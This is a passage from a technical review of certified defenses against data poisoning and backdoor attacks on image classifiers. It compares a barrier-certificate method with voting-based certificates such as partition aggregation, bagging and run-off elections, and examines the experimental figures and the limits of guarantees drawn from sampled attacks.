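| CIFAR-10 (0.1) | ℓ∞ | 0.40 | 0.09 | none | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.1) | ℓ∞ | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The barrier method has the larger radius in all nine rows. RAB certified no radius in four of them, and in the other five the barrier radius is 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. Those four rows are all at the higher accuracy targets for each dataset, and one likely reason is that voting models trained on noisy images are less accurate to begin with. In Weber and colleagues' experiments, RAB classified only about 57% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a certified accuracy of 50% would require a certificate for nearly every image that RAB gets right.

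It is also unclear whether the two methods were evaluated against the same attacker. RAB limits the total ℓ2 change across the training set, whereas the barrier certificate limits the change to each image. A tenth of the SVHN training set is about 7,300 images, so a radius of 0.07 per image corresponds to a total of 0.07 × √7,300 ≈ 6. With the 1,000 models and the noise level that Weber and colleagues used on MNIST, RAB certifies a total of only about 1.2, even when the vote is unanimous.

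The figure of 0.07 makes sense if RAB had a much smaller training set. Weber and colleagues started from trained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10. If RAB were fine-tuned on the same share of SVHN, an attacker who poisoned a tenth of the images would change about seven of them, and the required total would fall to about 0.2. Alternatively, 0.07 may be the total rather than the radius per image. RAB's radius per image over 7,300 poisoned images would then be less than 0.001, and the barrier method's numerical lead would be far larger than the table suggests. Taheri and colleagues do not state their settings for RAB.

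Another difficulty is that six of the nine rows use ℓ∞, while Weber and colleagues ran their experiments with an ℓ2 certificate. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.10 is a change of ℓ2 size 2.8, which exceeds the total of 1.2 even with only one poisoned image. RAB could reach an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10 with much stronger noise, or if the backdoor pattern changed only a few pixels, but then the guarantee would not cover every change that an ℓ∞ budget permits.

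### Do the backdoor radii fit the main results?

The backdoor experiments also raise a question about the main results, where the MNIST certificate of 0.13 at 90% accuracy is supposed to hold for any attack and any poisoned fraction. In the MNIST backdoor experiment, which uses the same norm and optimiser, the empirical radius at 90% accuracy is only 0.08, although the attacker changed just 15% of the images. At least one backdoor run with a budget slightly above 0.08, well inside the certified 0.13, must therefore have ended below 90% accuracy.

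The gap is much wider on SVHN. The ResNet has a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.67 at 60% accuracy. In the backdoor experiment, accuracy fell below 60% at a budget just above 0.12 and below 40% just above 0.16.

These results contradict each other only if the experiments used the same network and measured accuracy in the same way. Taheri and colleagues do not name the networks in the RAB comparison, and on SVHN they used a different optimiser from the one they used for the ResNet. They may also have measured accuracy on test images containing the backdoor trigger, and the training-time certificate does not cover such images. If none of these differences explains the conflict, the backdoor runs are counterexamples to the larger certificates. Until this is resolved, a developer worried about backdoors should not rely on a radius obtained from PGD runs.

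### What a certificate costs

Each certificate requires N training runs to fit the barrier and N̂ more to test it. The total per certificate ranges from 1,700 runs for a CNN on CIFAR-10 to 7,500 for an MLP on MNIST. If no experiments shared runs, all 13 together needed 57,000.

RAB also takes a lot of computation. It trains 1,000 models for MNIST or CIFAR-10, and all of them have to classify every new image. A developer who uses the barrier method deploys a single network and can discard the sampled ones.

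It is unclear whether the 53 minutes listed for the MNIST experiment, or the times listed for the other experiments, include the training. Taheri and colleagues used either a laptop or a machine with four Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The last column below shows how long each run would have taken if the listed time covered everything.

| Experiment | Runs (N + N̂) | Hardware | Listed time | Time per run |
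|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN, PGD (ℓ∞) | 4,000 + 1,800 = 5,800 | laptop | 53 min | 0.5 s |
| SVHN, MLP, backdoor | 4,000 + 1,500 = 5,500 | four H100s | 13 min | 0.1 s |
| SVHN, ResNet, PGD | 3,000 + 700 = 3,700 | four H100s | 84 min | 1.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN, PGD | 1,500 + 200 = 1,700 | laptop | 138 min | 4.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, bullseye polytope | 2,000 + 600 = 2,600 | four H100s | 81 min | 1.9 s |

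A ResNet-18 usually needs minutes to learn CIFAR-10 well, even on fast hardware, so 1.9 seconds is far too short for ordinary training. In the MNIST experiment, half a second is also too short for a laptop to poison all 60,000 images, because PGD takes 40 steps on each image, or 2.4 million image updates per run. The researchers could have avoided most of this work by making the poison once and rescaling it for each budget, but they do not describe doing so.

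However, the listed times seem to include some of the work of generating the runs. Two SVHN experiments use the same hardware, the same MLP size, the same number of barrier network layers, and 5,500 runs each, but the backdoor version took 13 minutes and the PGD version 27. Fitting the barrier should take about as long in both cases, so the extra time probably went into the attack or the training. Taheri and colleagues also cite these times when they describe how much computation the many training runs require. Our best guess is that the times include the runs but that the runs were very short, perhaps on only part of the training set.

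A realistic training procedure would require much more computation. If each run took ten minutes on one graphics processor, the 2,600 runs for the CIFAR-10 ResNet would take 18 days. The barrier network adds to the computation because it takes every parameter of the model as an input. For ResNet-18, a first layer of 100 units would have 1.1 billion weights, a hundred times as many as ResNet-18 has.

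The method is model-agnostic, but each certificate is based on runs of one network under one training procedure, so a developer who changes the network or the optimiser needs a new set of runs.

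## Does the guarantee hold for attacks that were not sampled?

Taheri and colleagues argue that their certificate does not depend on the attack because a barrier takes only the model's parameters as input. The attack, the optimiser and the network's architecture affect the path the parameters follow during training, but the barrier uses only that path. They therefore call the framework fully agnostic, meaning that users do not have to specify the attack strategy, the backdoor pattern or the poisoned fraction.

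This argument is correct for a barrier that meets the conditions exactly, because the step condition then covers every poisoning within the budget. But the researchers fit and test a learned barrier on sampled runs, and they have to choose an attack and a poisoned fraction to produce those runs. Taheri and colleagues correctly write that these details enter only through the sampled runs, and those runs are also the only evidence for the guarantee.

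### Every attack, or most sampled attacks?

Three different guarantees are possible for a given budget:

- **Worst case:** whatever the permitted poisoning, every training run ends with a safe model.
- **Every attack, most runs:** whatever the permitted poisoning, at most a share ε of training runs end with an unsafe model.
- **Most sampled attacks:** if someone draws the poisoning and the training run together from a stated distribution, at most a share ε of the draws end with an unsafe model.

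Taheri and colleagues prove a guarantee for all but a share ε of the poisoning scenarios drawn from a distribution. Their main theorem sounds as if it covers every attack, because it states that the loss of accuracy stays within the tolerance for all poisonings inside the radius, with a violation probability of at most ε. But the guarantee they prove can hold even if some attack inside the radius ruins every model, as long as the distribution rarely produces that attack.

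Taheri and Zamani likewise promise that accuracy stays above a threshold, with a certified probability, for any attacker within the budget. Their exact theorem proves this, because its probability is only over the randomness of training. When they check the theorem's conditions on samples, the sampled attacks again limit the guarantee. Their abstract no longer mentions the contamination level, but it still describes the poisoning as worst-case and the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack strategy.

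Neither paper seems to have public reviews, but reviewers have raised a similar issue elsewhere. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), a paper on changed test images, urged its authors to distinguish clearly between certified and probabilistic guarantees.

### Attacks that the sampling never produces

A poisoning of all 60,000 MNIST training images consists of 47 million numbers, one for each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) explores only a tiny part of this space. Any poisoning that PGD would never produce has probability zero under the sampling distribution, so all such poisonings could succeed without raising ε. Even a billion PGD runs without a failure would provide no guarantee against a different attack.

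Sampling the poisonings completely at random would give every region of the space some probability, but it would make the certificate worse. In the earlier one-parameter example, a model learns the average of some numbers and is safe if it ends within 1 of the clean average, and the true radius is 1.

Suppose each simulated attack moves each of 10,000 numbers by a random amount between −40 and 40. The changes largely cancel, so the average typically moves by only about 0.23. The probability that it moves by more than 1 is about 1 in 67,000, so 1,800 runs have a 97% chance of showing no failure. The developer would then report a radius of 40 with ε = 0.005 and 99.99% confidence. This is correct for random attacks, but the radius is 40 times too large for an attacker who moves all the numbers in the same direction.

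PGD is far more dangerous than random noise because it searches for changes that raise the model's error, but it may not be the most harmful attack on training. An attacker who can change every image could instead add a faint pattern to each one, with a different pattern for each digit. The network might learn to recognise the patterns instead of the digits, and would then do badly on clean test images, which have no patterns. At the MNIST radius of 0.13, the pattern could be 33 grey levels bright on a mostly black background, which a network could easily detect. PGD changes each image separately and does not search for such shortcuts.

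Sampling makes more sense in control engineering, where disturbances usually come from nature rather than from an attacker who looks for exceptions to the guarantee. If an engineer tests an aircraft on gusts drawn from the same distribution as real gusts, ε limits the failure rate in service. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees hold for any distribution of states, provided the samples come from the same distribution. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use sampling to check neural certificates for randomly disturbed systems. They state that a small set of exceptions may remain and that the method guarantees nothing inside it.

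### Why closeness to the empirical radius is not tightness

Taheri and colleagues call their certificates tight because the certified radius is close to the empirical one. For a worst-case certificate, this would be a sound inference, since the true radius lies between the two:

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ empirical radius

If the certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, a certified radius of 0.13 and an empirical radius of 0.14 place the true radius between those values. For a certificate based on sampled attacks, we know only that the certified and true radii are both at most the empirical radius, so the certified radius can be larger than the true one. If a stronger attack did more than the tolerated damage at a budget of 0.05, the true radius would be below 0.05, but the certified radius would still be 93% of the empirical radius obtained with PGD.

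A weak attack makes the certificate look better. Replacing PGD with an attack that does almost nothing would keep accuracy high at larger budgets and increase the empirical radius. The certified radius would probably grow too, because the search for it starts at the empirical radius. By contrast, the choice of test attack in a worst-case certifier affects only the upper bound.

### Different radii for different attacks

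The published results contain three cases where the dataset, norm and certified accuracy are the same but the attack differs:

| Setting | Certified accuracy | Certified radius, PGD | Certified radius, backdoor | Empirical radius, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On SVHN the PGD radius is 15 times the backdoor radius. On MNIST the two radii differ at 90% accuracy but are almost equal at 80%.

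If both certificates in a table row were for the same network and covered every attack, both would be lower bounds on the same true radius, and a developer could quote the larger one. If each certificate covers only its own attack, the developer has to use the smaller one. The empirical radii support the second reading, because some backdoor runs failed well inside the PGD radius.

However, the networks and settings may differ, and the backdoor figures, which come from the comparison with RAB, probably measure something else. On SVHN, with a tenth of the images poisoned, the failures at 60% accuracy began at an ℓ2 budget just above 0.12. Spread evenly over an image, this shifts each colour value by about half a level out of 255. Changes this small in a tenth of the training images seem unlikely to ruin a network's accuracy on clean test images.

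The figure also conflicts with another backdoor result from the same paper. An MLP on SVHN, again with a tenth of the images poisoned, has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.32 at 60% accuracy. No single value can change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, so every change within an ℓ2 budget of 0.12 is also within that ℓ∞ radius. Both results use backdoors, so a difference between PGD and backdoors cannot explain the conflict.

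The RAB comparison most likely concerns changed test images. Its three combinations of dataset, norm and optimiser match three of the test-time backdoor experiments, although only the CIFAR-10 one has the same poisoned fraction. None of the listed training-time experiments uses a backdoor on MNIST, and a companion plot for SVHN is also labelled as test-time. If this is right, the backdoor radii do not disprove the PGD certificates.

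The PGD certificates remain untested against other attacks. Taheri and colleagues report no experiment that fits a barrier on PGD runs and tests it on runs with another attack, which would be the obvious check. Only two of their training-time experiments use different attacks with the same dataset, type of network and norm (an MLP on MNIST, with PGD in one and bullseye polytope in the other), and these also differ in optimiser and poisoned fraction. For the main MNIST certificate, 1,800 more runs with a different attack would be enough for a useful answer.

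### An attacker who uses the whole budget

ε can understate the risk even against PGD, because the sampled budgets are spread evenly from zero to a maximum. The failure rate is therefore an average over weak and strong attacks, but a real attacker has little reason to use a weak one.

Suppose all 1,800 fresh runs for the MNIST certificate have budgets between 0 and 0.13. About 90 would lie in the top 5% of the range, above 0.1235. If none of the 90 fails, the usual formula gives an ε of about 0.10 for attacks in that top 5%. So the results are compatible with one in ten attacks near the maximum budget succeeding, even though the average success rate over all budgets is at most one in 200.

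The CIFAR-10 CNN has only 200 fresh runs, and about ten of them would lie in the top 5%. With so few runs, the test can't rule out even a 60% success rate for near-maximal attacks.

Developers can easily avoid this problem by running all the fresh attacks at the full budget. With 1,800 such runs, ε = 0.005 would apply directly to an attacker who uses PGD at the full budget. Developers could also test some smaller budgets, in case the damage does not always grow with the budget.

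### What does the barrier add?

Checking the final models directly gives the same ε without a barrier, and it can still give a guarantee when a few models fail. If three of 1,800 models lost too much accuracy, the standard calculation would raise ε from 0.005 to about 0.009 at the same confidence. In the barrier procedure, even one violated constraint with a positive margin forces a lower radius.

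The barrier adds something only if it provides information about steps or attacks that the developer has not sampled. The exact step condition does this, but the sampled check applies it only at the first and last parameters of each run. If the researchers also sampled parameters during training and found that the condition holds for all but a share ε of them, the exceptions could add up over the steps. With batches of 64 images, one pass over MNIST takes 938 steps. At ε = 0.005, the total would be 938 × 0.005, which is more than 4, so the bound would be useless. Keeping the total below 5% would require about 173,000 sampled states, spread over the steps in the right proportions.

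Alternatively, the researchers could treat a whole run as one sample and require the barrier to stay at or below zero at every step. This avoids the accumulation, and 1,800 runs would again give an ε of 0.005. But passing this test would only establish that the run's final model is safe, which the developer can find out by measuring that model's accuracy.

Prior knowledge about the system could extend the guarantee beyond the sampled points. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) notes that earlier sampling methods for random systems typically need Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. If the barrier condition holds at one point with a margin of 0.01, it must also hold within a distance of 0.01/L of that point.

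That is useful when there are only a few dimensions, because a reasonable number of points can cover the whole space. The MNIST network has about 1.2 million parameters, so halving the grid spacing would multiply the number of points by 2^(1.2 million). A Lipschitz limit on how training responds to changed images would face a similar problem, because it takes 47 million numbers to describe an attack.

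Kong and colleagues show that exact checking takes much longer as the number of dimensions grows. Their exact method divides the space into cells and proves that the certificate conditions hold throughout each one. For one family of random systems, this took about 71 minutes in four dimensions and nearly 32 hours in five, with 342,208 cells. Their sampling method handled ten dimensions in 94 seconds using a million samples, but it provides only the weaker guarantee.

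They also tried sampling with certificates that had only gone through ordinary pre-training, without adjusting the last layer to fit the samples. In every case study, at least one of the 100,000 or more samples violated a condition. Taheri and colleagues test their barriers on at most 2,500 fresh runs, which can easily miss rare violations.

Testing many candidate radii on the same fresh runs also slightly weakens the guarantee. An experiment that tries up to 20 radii for each of ten accuracy targets involves up to 200 tests. With 1,800 runs, dividing β by 200 to allow for them would raise ε from 0.005 to 0.008. But the calculation is invalid if the researchers use the fresh runs that violated a condition to refit the barrier. Wu and colleagues found a related mistake in an earlier method, whose guarantee was invalid because its proof reused the same samples in two layers.

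### How much clean data does the defender need?

The algorithm takes a clean training set and a clean test set as inputs. A defender who does not know the clean model's accuracy can set a required accuracy instead. But this undermines the proof, which counts an untrained model as safe only because it is compared with an untrained clean model. If the required accuracy is fixed at 95%, an untrained model with 10% accuracy is unsafe.

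The time-dependent barrier of Taheri and Zamani avoids this problem. Control engineers use the same idea when the unsafe region moves. In *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) calculated the probability of avoiding moving obstacles, and time-varying barriers gave tighter bounds than state-of-the-art methods. But a time-dependent barrier still has to be tested on sampled attacks, so it does not extend the guarantee to attacks that were not sampled.

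The clean training set is harder to replace, because the budget is the distance between a poisoned image and its clean original. A defender who has only the poisoned images would have to simulate further attacks on top of the real one. Even a worst-case certificate obtained this way would cover training sets close to the poisoned set. If the clean set were among them, the defender would learn that a model trained on clean data would also have met the required accuracy. But the defender wants to know about the model they have, which was trained on the poisoned images.

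Developers can measure a finished model's accuracy directly on a clean test set, whatever the attack was. With 10,000 clean images, the measurement is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points (at 95% confidence, for a model that scores 90%). The certificate covers accuracy over the whole test set, which many developers want to know, but overall accuracy is also the easiest property to check after training.

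The certificate is therefore most useful before the real data arrive. For example, a developer with a clean reference dataset could use it to estimate how much tampering a training procedure can withstand, then decide how carefully to control the sources of new data.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows the training procedure can run the same simulations as the defender. If one in 200 sampled attacks succeeds, as ε = 0.005 allows, an attacker who tries 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. Trying 1,000 attacks takes fewer runs than the 5,800 used for the MNIST certificate.

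An attack that succeeds on a simulated model will probably work on the defender's model too if the poison itself caused the failure, but the attacker cannot count on this if the cause was an unlucky random start. The original certificate combines both causes in ε. Taheri and Zamani partly separate them by assigning a separate probability to the randomness of training, which makes their guarantee easier to interpret.

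Attackers may also adapt during training. If a model learns continuously from user feedback, an attacker can observe its behaviour and choose the next poisoned examples accordingly. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, an article from the software company ServiceNow, compares this to a game in which the attacker makes each move to reduce the model's accuracy. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a certificate for this kind of poisoning.

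An exact barrier would also cover attackers who choose each batch after seeing the current parameters, because its step condition applies to every permitted poisoning at every point where the barrier is at or below zero. The sampled runs, however, use datasets poisoned before training starts, so they include no attacks that respond to the model as it learns.

### How far can better sampling go?

The most practical improvement is to sample several attacks and keep the smallest radius. If a developer divides 1,800 fresh runs equally among three attacks and sees no failures, ε is about 0.015 for each attack. Keeping ε at 0.005 for each would take 5,400 runs. The certificate would then summarize how the training procedure performs against known attacks, including any the developer designed specifically to break it, but it would still not cover attacks left out of the sample.

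Taheri and colleagues sometimes test with all of the training data poisoned. This would cover every smaller fraction if they used the worst attack, but with a particular attack, poisoning more images can do less harm. For example, a faint mark on every training image does not help the network tell the digits apart, so the network can ignore it. The same mark on only the sevens, about a tenth of the images, gives the network a shortcut for recognising a seven.

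Poisoning every image with PGD may also be less harmful than expected for such a high fraction, because training on PGD images with their correct labels resembles adversarial training, a common method for making networks more robust. A developer who wants to cover an unknown fraction should therefore sample several fractions as well as several attacks.

The developer could also use the computation to search for the worst attack instead of sampling typical ones. Finding a harmful attack lowers the empirical radius, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists unless the search is exhaustive. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* makes the search exhaustive by expressing the poisoning, the training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. The solution is a worst-case attack, so no unsampled attack can do more damage, but the paper's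 experiments cover only small models.

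## What can be guaranteed when poisoned images may be changed in any way?

A defence can also cover attacks that nobody has sampled if it limits how much any one training example can influence the final classifier. The proof depends only on how many examples the attacker changes, so the attacker may replace an image with noise, give it a wrong label, paste a trigger into it or add an image unlike anything in earlier attacks.

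*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the simplest version. A developer divides the training set into k parts by a fixed rule, trains one network (the base learner) on each part, and lets the k networks vote on every test image. Each training example belongs to exactly one part, so inserting or removing it can change only one network and therefore only one vote.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph, and 30 choose "truck", 12 choose "ship" and eight choose something else. With one example, an attacker can at most change one vote from "truck" to "ship", which shrinks the lead of 18 by two. Nine such examples tie the vote at 21 each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the labels, so the prediction survives nine insertions or removals if "truck" comes before "ship" in that order, and eight if it comes after. The certified radius is half the lead, rounded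 down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the rival would win a tie.

The proof assumes that a single poisoned example can make a network vote however the attacker likes. This is pessimistic, but it means the proof needs no theory of how networks learn.

### The splitting rule

Changing an example must not affect any of the other parts, so the rule that assigns examples to parts may use only the example itself. If the rule used an example's position in the file, an attacker could insert one image at the top and push every later image into a different part. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the part's number.

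They also sort the images within each part and fix the random seed, so that training on the same part always produces the same network. Otherwise, a network trained on a part with no poisoned images could still change its vote by chance.

An attacker who knows the rule can choose which part each poisoned image goes to by changing a pixel or two. The guarantee already covers the worst case, in which every poisoned image reaches a different network and flips its vote.

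Because of this rule, altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. Brightening one pixel by one level raises the sum by one and moves the image to the next part. The network that lost the image and the network that gained it may both change their votes. A radius of nine therefore covers only four altered images.

The same argument works for data other than images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to the edges and labels of a graph. These are not independent of one another, but the argument still holds as long as no item affects which part another item goes to.

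### Why the counts are small

With the training set split into 3,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half of the MNIST test images against 509 insertions or removals, or 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, their best result for half of the test images was nine insertions or removals, or 0.018%. Altering an image counts as one removal and one insertion, so these guarantees cover 254 altered images on MNIST (0.42%) and four on CIFAR-10 (0.008%).

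| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

More parts mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each network then learns from fewer images. On MNIST this hardly matters. A network that has seen only 20 digits is wrong half the time, but the networks make different mistakes, so a vote among 3,000 of them is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 1,000 parts leaves each network with 50 images, far too few to learn ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The vote is then right on fewer than half of the test images, so fewer than half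 can be certified, however small the attack.

Even a unanimous vote can tolerate only about k/2 changes. If each of the k parts holds m images, the training set has km images, and the largest share that any certificate of this kind can cover is (k/2)/(km) = 1/(2m). This is 2.5% for parts of 20 images and 0.05% for parts of 1,000. A larger training set does not raise this limit. Doubling the number of images allows twice as many parts of the same size, so the number of tolerated changes doubles but their share of the training set stays the same.

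### Overlapping parts

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get larger radii by using each image to train several networks. They cut the training set into kd small pieces, build kd overlapping parts from d pieces each, and train one network on each part. The parts are as large as before, on average, and each piece goes to d networks, so one poisoned image can still influence only 1/k of the votes.

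The gain comes from knowing which networks' votes a poisoned image can change. With separate parts, the attacker can pick networks that vote for the leading label, and each vote switched to the runner-up cuts that label's lead by two. With overlapping parts, an image affects a fixed group of d networks. Some of these may already vote for another label, so changing their votes cuts the lead by less.

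For example, take k = 50 and d = 10, so 500 networks vote, with 300 for "truck" and 120 for "ship". An image that reached ten networks all voting for "truck" would cut the lead of 180 by 20, and nine such images would produce a tie, as before. But suppose even the groups most useful to the attacker contain eight votes for "truck", one for "ship" and one for "frog". Turning all the votes in one such group to "ship" cuts the lead by 8 × 2 + 1 = 17. Ten images then leave "truck" ahead by ten votes, so the radius is ten instead of nine.

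Wang and colleagues found gains of about this size on CIFAR-10. With k = 50 and d = 32, the finer count raised the radius for 38% of the test images, by 1.18 on average. The share of test images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this took 1,600 networks instead of 50.

### A run-off between the top two labels

A network gives every label a score, so a network that votes for "frog" still ranks "truck" above or below "ship". A simple majority vote ignores this ranking. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses it by adding a second round after the ordinary vote, in which every network votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher.

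Suppose the first round gives "truck" 20 votes, "ship" 14, "frog" 8 and "deer" 8, and "truck" wins ties. Under a majority vote, "truck" leads by six, so the result tolerates three changed votes. If 12 of the 16 networks that chose "frog" or "deer" score "truck" above "ship", "truck" wins the run-off 32 to 18, and an attacker must change eight votes to reverse it.

The attacker has other options, however, and the certificate must use the one that needs the fewest changes. The attacker could keep "truck" out of the run-off by lifting two labels above it in the first round. This takes seven changes, for example moving one vote from "truck" to "ship" and six from "truck" to "frog", which leaves "ship" with 15 votes, "frog" with 14 and "truck" with 13. Alternatively, the attacker could replace "ship" in the run-off with "frog" or "deer". This also takes at least eight changes if "truck" would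 beat them at least as clearly as it beats "ship". So the run-off tolerates six changes, twice as many as the majority vote.

Rezaei and colleagues also trained several networks on each separate part, with different random seeds, and averaged their scores before the vote. Each vote then depends less on luck in training. The table shows certified accuracy with 1,200 parts for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, or the same values of k where the parts overlap. All the other methods use 16 times as many networks as the first.

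| Method | MNIST, 100 changes (0.17%) | MNIST, 400 changes (0.67%) | CIFAR-10, 10 changes (0.02%) | CIFAR-10, 20 changes (0.04%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, majority vote | 92.1% | 61.8% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Overlapping parts, majority vote | 92.8% | 62.4% | 48.9% | 19.9% |
| Overlapping parts, run-off | 92.8% | 65.3% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| Separate parts, 16 averaged networks each, run-off | 92.7% | 69.7% | 52.7% | 27.5% |

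The improvements are largest for large attacks and are close to zero for small ones, where accuracy without poisoning is the main limit. The run-off adds almost nothing to the training time. For 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training the networks for a run-off over separate parts took about three hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for overlapping parts with d = 16.

Rezaei and colleagues also report much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 32 averaged networks per part, at 61.5% for ten changes and 47.6% for twenty. These figures need confirmation, because going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised certified accuracy at ten changes only from 77.8% to 77.9% on a dataset of German traffic signs, and it is hard to see why the same step would add nine points on CIFAR-10. The run-off cannot be the reason, because it adds at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 when the networks stay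 the same.

Whether or not that row is counted, the best published figures for arbitrary changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear to date from 2023. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes voting among models trained on separate parts of the data as the state of the art against general poisoning, but its new results cover only changed labels.

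### Random subsets

Bagging, an older technique, trains each base learner on a random sample of the training set. One poisoned image can appear in many samples, but most small samples contain no poisoned images. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) used this fact to derive a certificate.

Let the training set have n images, of which the attacker has altered r, and let each network train on s images drawn at random, with repeats allowed. A sample misses all the altered images with probability (1 − r/n)^s, so the share of networks that the attacker can influence is

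1 − (1 − r/n)^s

At worst, every network the attacker can influence switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The prediction is safe if its lead, as a share of the votes, is more than twice the share of networks the attacker can influence. With 100 altered images among MNIST's 60,000 and samples of 100 images, that share is about 15%, so the lead must exceed 31 percentage points.

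The same lead protects against about 160 insertions or 220 removals. Altering an image is more powerful than inserting or removing one because it removes a good example and adds a bad one. Jia and colleagues count an alteration as one change, while Levine and Feizi count it as two.

The formula requires a vote over all possible samples, and nobody can compute that vote. Jia and colleagues estimate its result by training 1,000 networks and subtract a safety margin. The chance that the certificate is wrong for even one of the 10,000 test images is then at most 0.001. As in Rose and Oprea's method, an attacker cannot exploit this chance of error. But Wang and colleagues point out that the bound applies to a fixed number of test images. Unlike a count over fixed parts, which has no error rate, this method will accumulate errors in an online service that classifies new images indefinitely.

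On MNIST, Jia and colleagues used bagging to certify an accuracy of 91.1% with 100 poisoned images, or 0.17% of the training set. In the guarantee for separate parts, each altered image counts as two changes, so 100 altered images are 200 changes. Wang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 86.5% at that size with 1,200 parts. Bagging therefore does better at this attack size, although the two methods' figures for "100" are almost equal.

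On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report the opposite ranking: against ten poisoned images, separate parts certify over 46% and random subsets less than 40%. They note that the threat models differ and argue that insertions are the most realistic attack. If the attacker instead alters ten existing images, these count as twenty changes, and separate parts certify about 34%. In that case, it is unclear which method certifies more.

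Jia and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without assumptions about the base learner. For any larger attack, there is a learner that produces the same votes on the clean data but lets the attack succeed or force a tie. Improving on this radius therefore requires more information, such as how particular groups of networks vote or how the networks learn.

### A certificate from privacy

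Differential privacy instead limits each example's influence by adding noise during training, so that no single example can change the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed factor, apart from a tiny allowance. Jia and colleagues describe how Ma and others used this in 2019 to bound a poisoned model's average accuracy over the whole test set. As with voting, the developer does not specify the attack, and the bound can be computed for any number of poisoned examples. But the factor multiplies with each additional poisoned example. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, one example could change a probability by a factor of about 1.35, so fifty could change it by a factor of more than three million. With fifty poisoned images, the method certified an accuracy of zero even on the easy task of telling ones from sevens, while bagging certified 97%. The method also works only with training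 algorithms that can be made differentially private.

### What the defender has to know

None of these voting methods requires the developer to specify an attack algorithm or the fraction of the data that is poisoned. The guarantee still covers the worst case, up to a number of changes that the vote determines for each test image.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) emphasise in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the training set does not have to be clean either. Turning a poisoned set back into the clean one takes as many insertions and removals as the poisoning did, so a developer can count votes on a training set that may already be poisoned. If the radius for a photograph is nine, every training set within nine changes of this one gives the same prediction. If the attacker made at most nine changes, the original clean set is one of these, and the attack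 has not affected the prediction.

The developer still has to judge whether nine is a plausible limit. An attack can also shrink the radius the developer sees. Suppose a photograph has a lead of 18 on clean data and the attacker makes five changes, cutting it to eight. The prediction stays the same, but the radius is now only four, so the developer can no longer prove that five changes did no harm. Published radii are usually calculated from a clean training set, so a developer with a poisoned one may be able to confirm safety only for attacks about half as large as the published radius.

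The proof also holds for any test image, including one that carries a backdoor trigger. If the developer certifies an image with the trigger, its label is the same one the voting networks would have given it after clean training. However, the published accuracies are for images without the trigger. A backdoor may cause several networks to vote incorrectly only when the trigger is present, so the lead on an image with the trigger can be much smaller.

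Counting certified images somewhat underestimates the accuracy that can be guaranteed over a whole test set, because each certificate assumes that the attacker concentrates on that one image. If an attacker with one poisoned example could flip either of two correct predictions but not both, neither is certified, yet at least one will stay correct. For an attack of one change on CIFAR-10, with 50 separate parts, Wang and colleagues certified 67.9% of test images as correct but could guarantee 68.8% accuracy over the whole test set.

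### Making the votes stronger

The main drawback of these guarantees is lower accuracy. A vote among 50 networks, each trained on a separate part of the data, gets 70% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, whereas a single network trained on all the images can exceed 90%. Training time is less of an obstacle, since each network learns from few images. Levine and Feizi's 50 CIFAR-10 networks took about 75 minutes in total to train on one graphics processor, and their 1,200 MNIST networks took under seven hours. But classifying a new image takes more computation than with a single network, because every network has to process it.

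The accuracy loss is much smaller if each network does not have to learn everything from its own part of the training set. Levine and Feizi showed this for an attacker who can change labels but not images. Because the images can be trusted, all the networks can share features learned from the whole training set without labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels, or 0.8% of the training set. If the attacker may change anything, half are certified against only nine insertions or removals.

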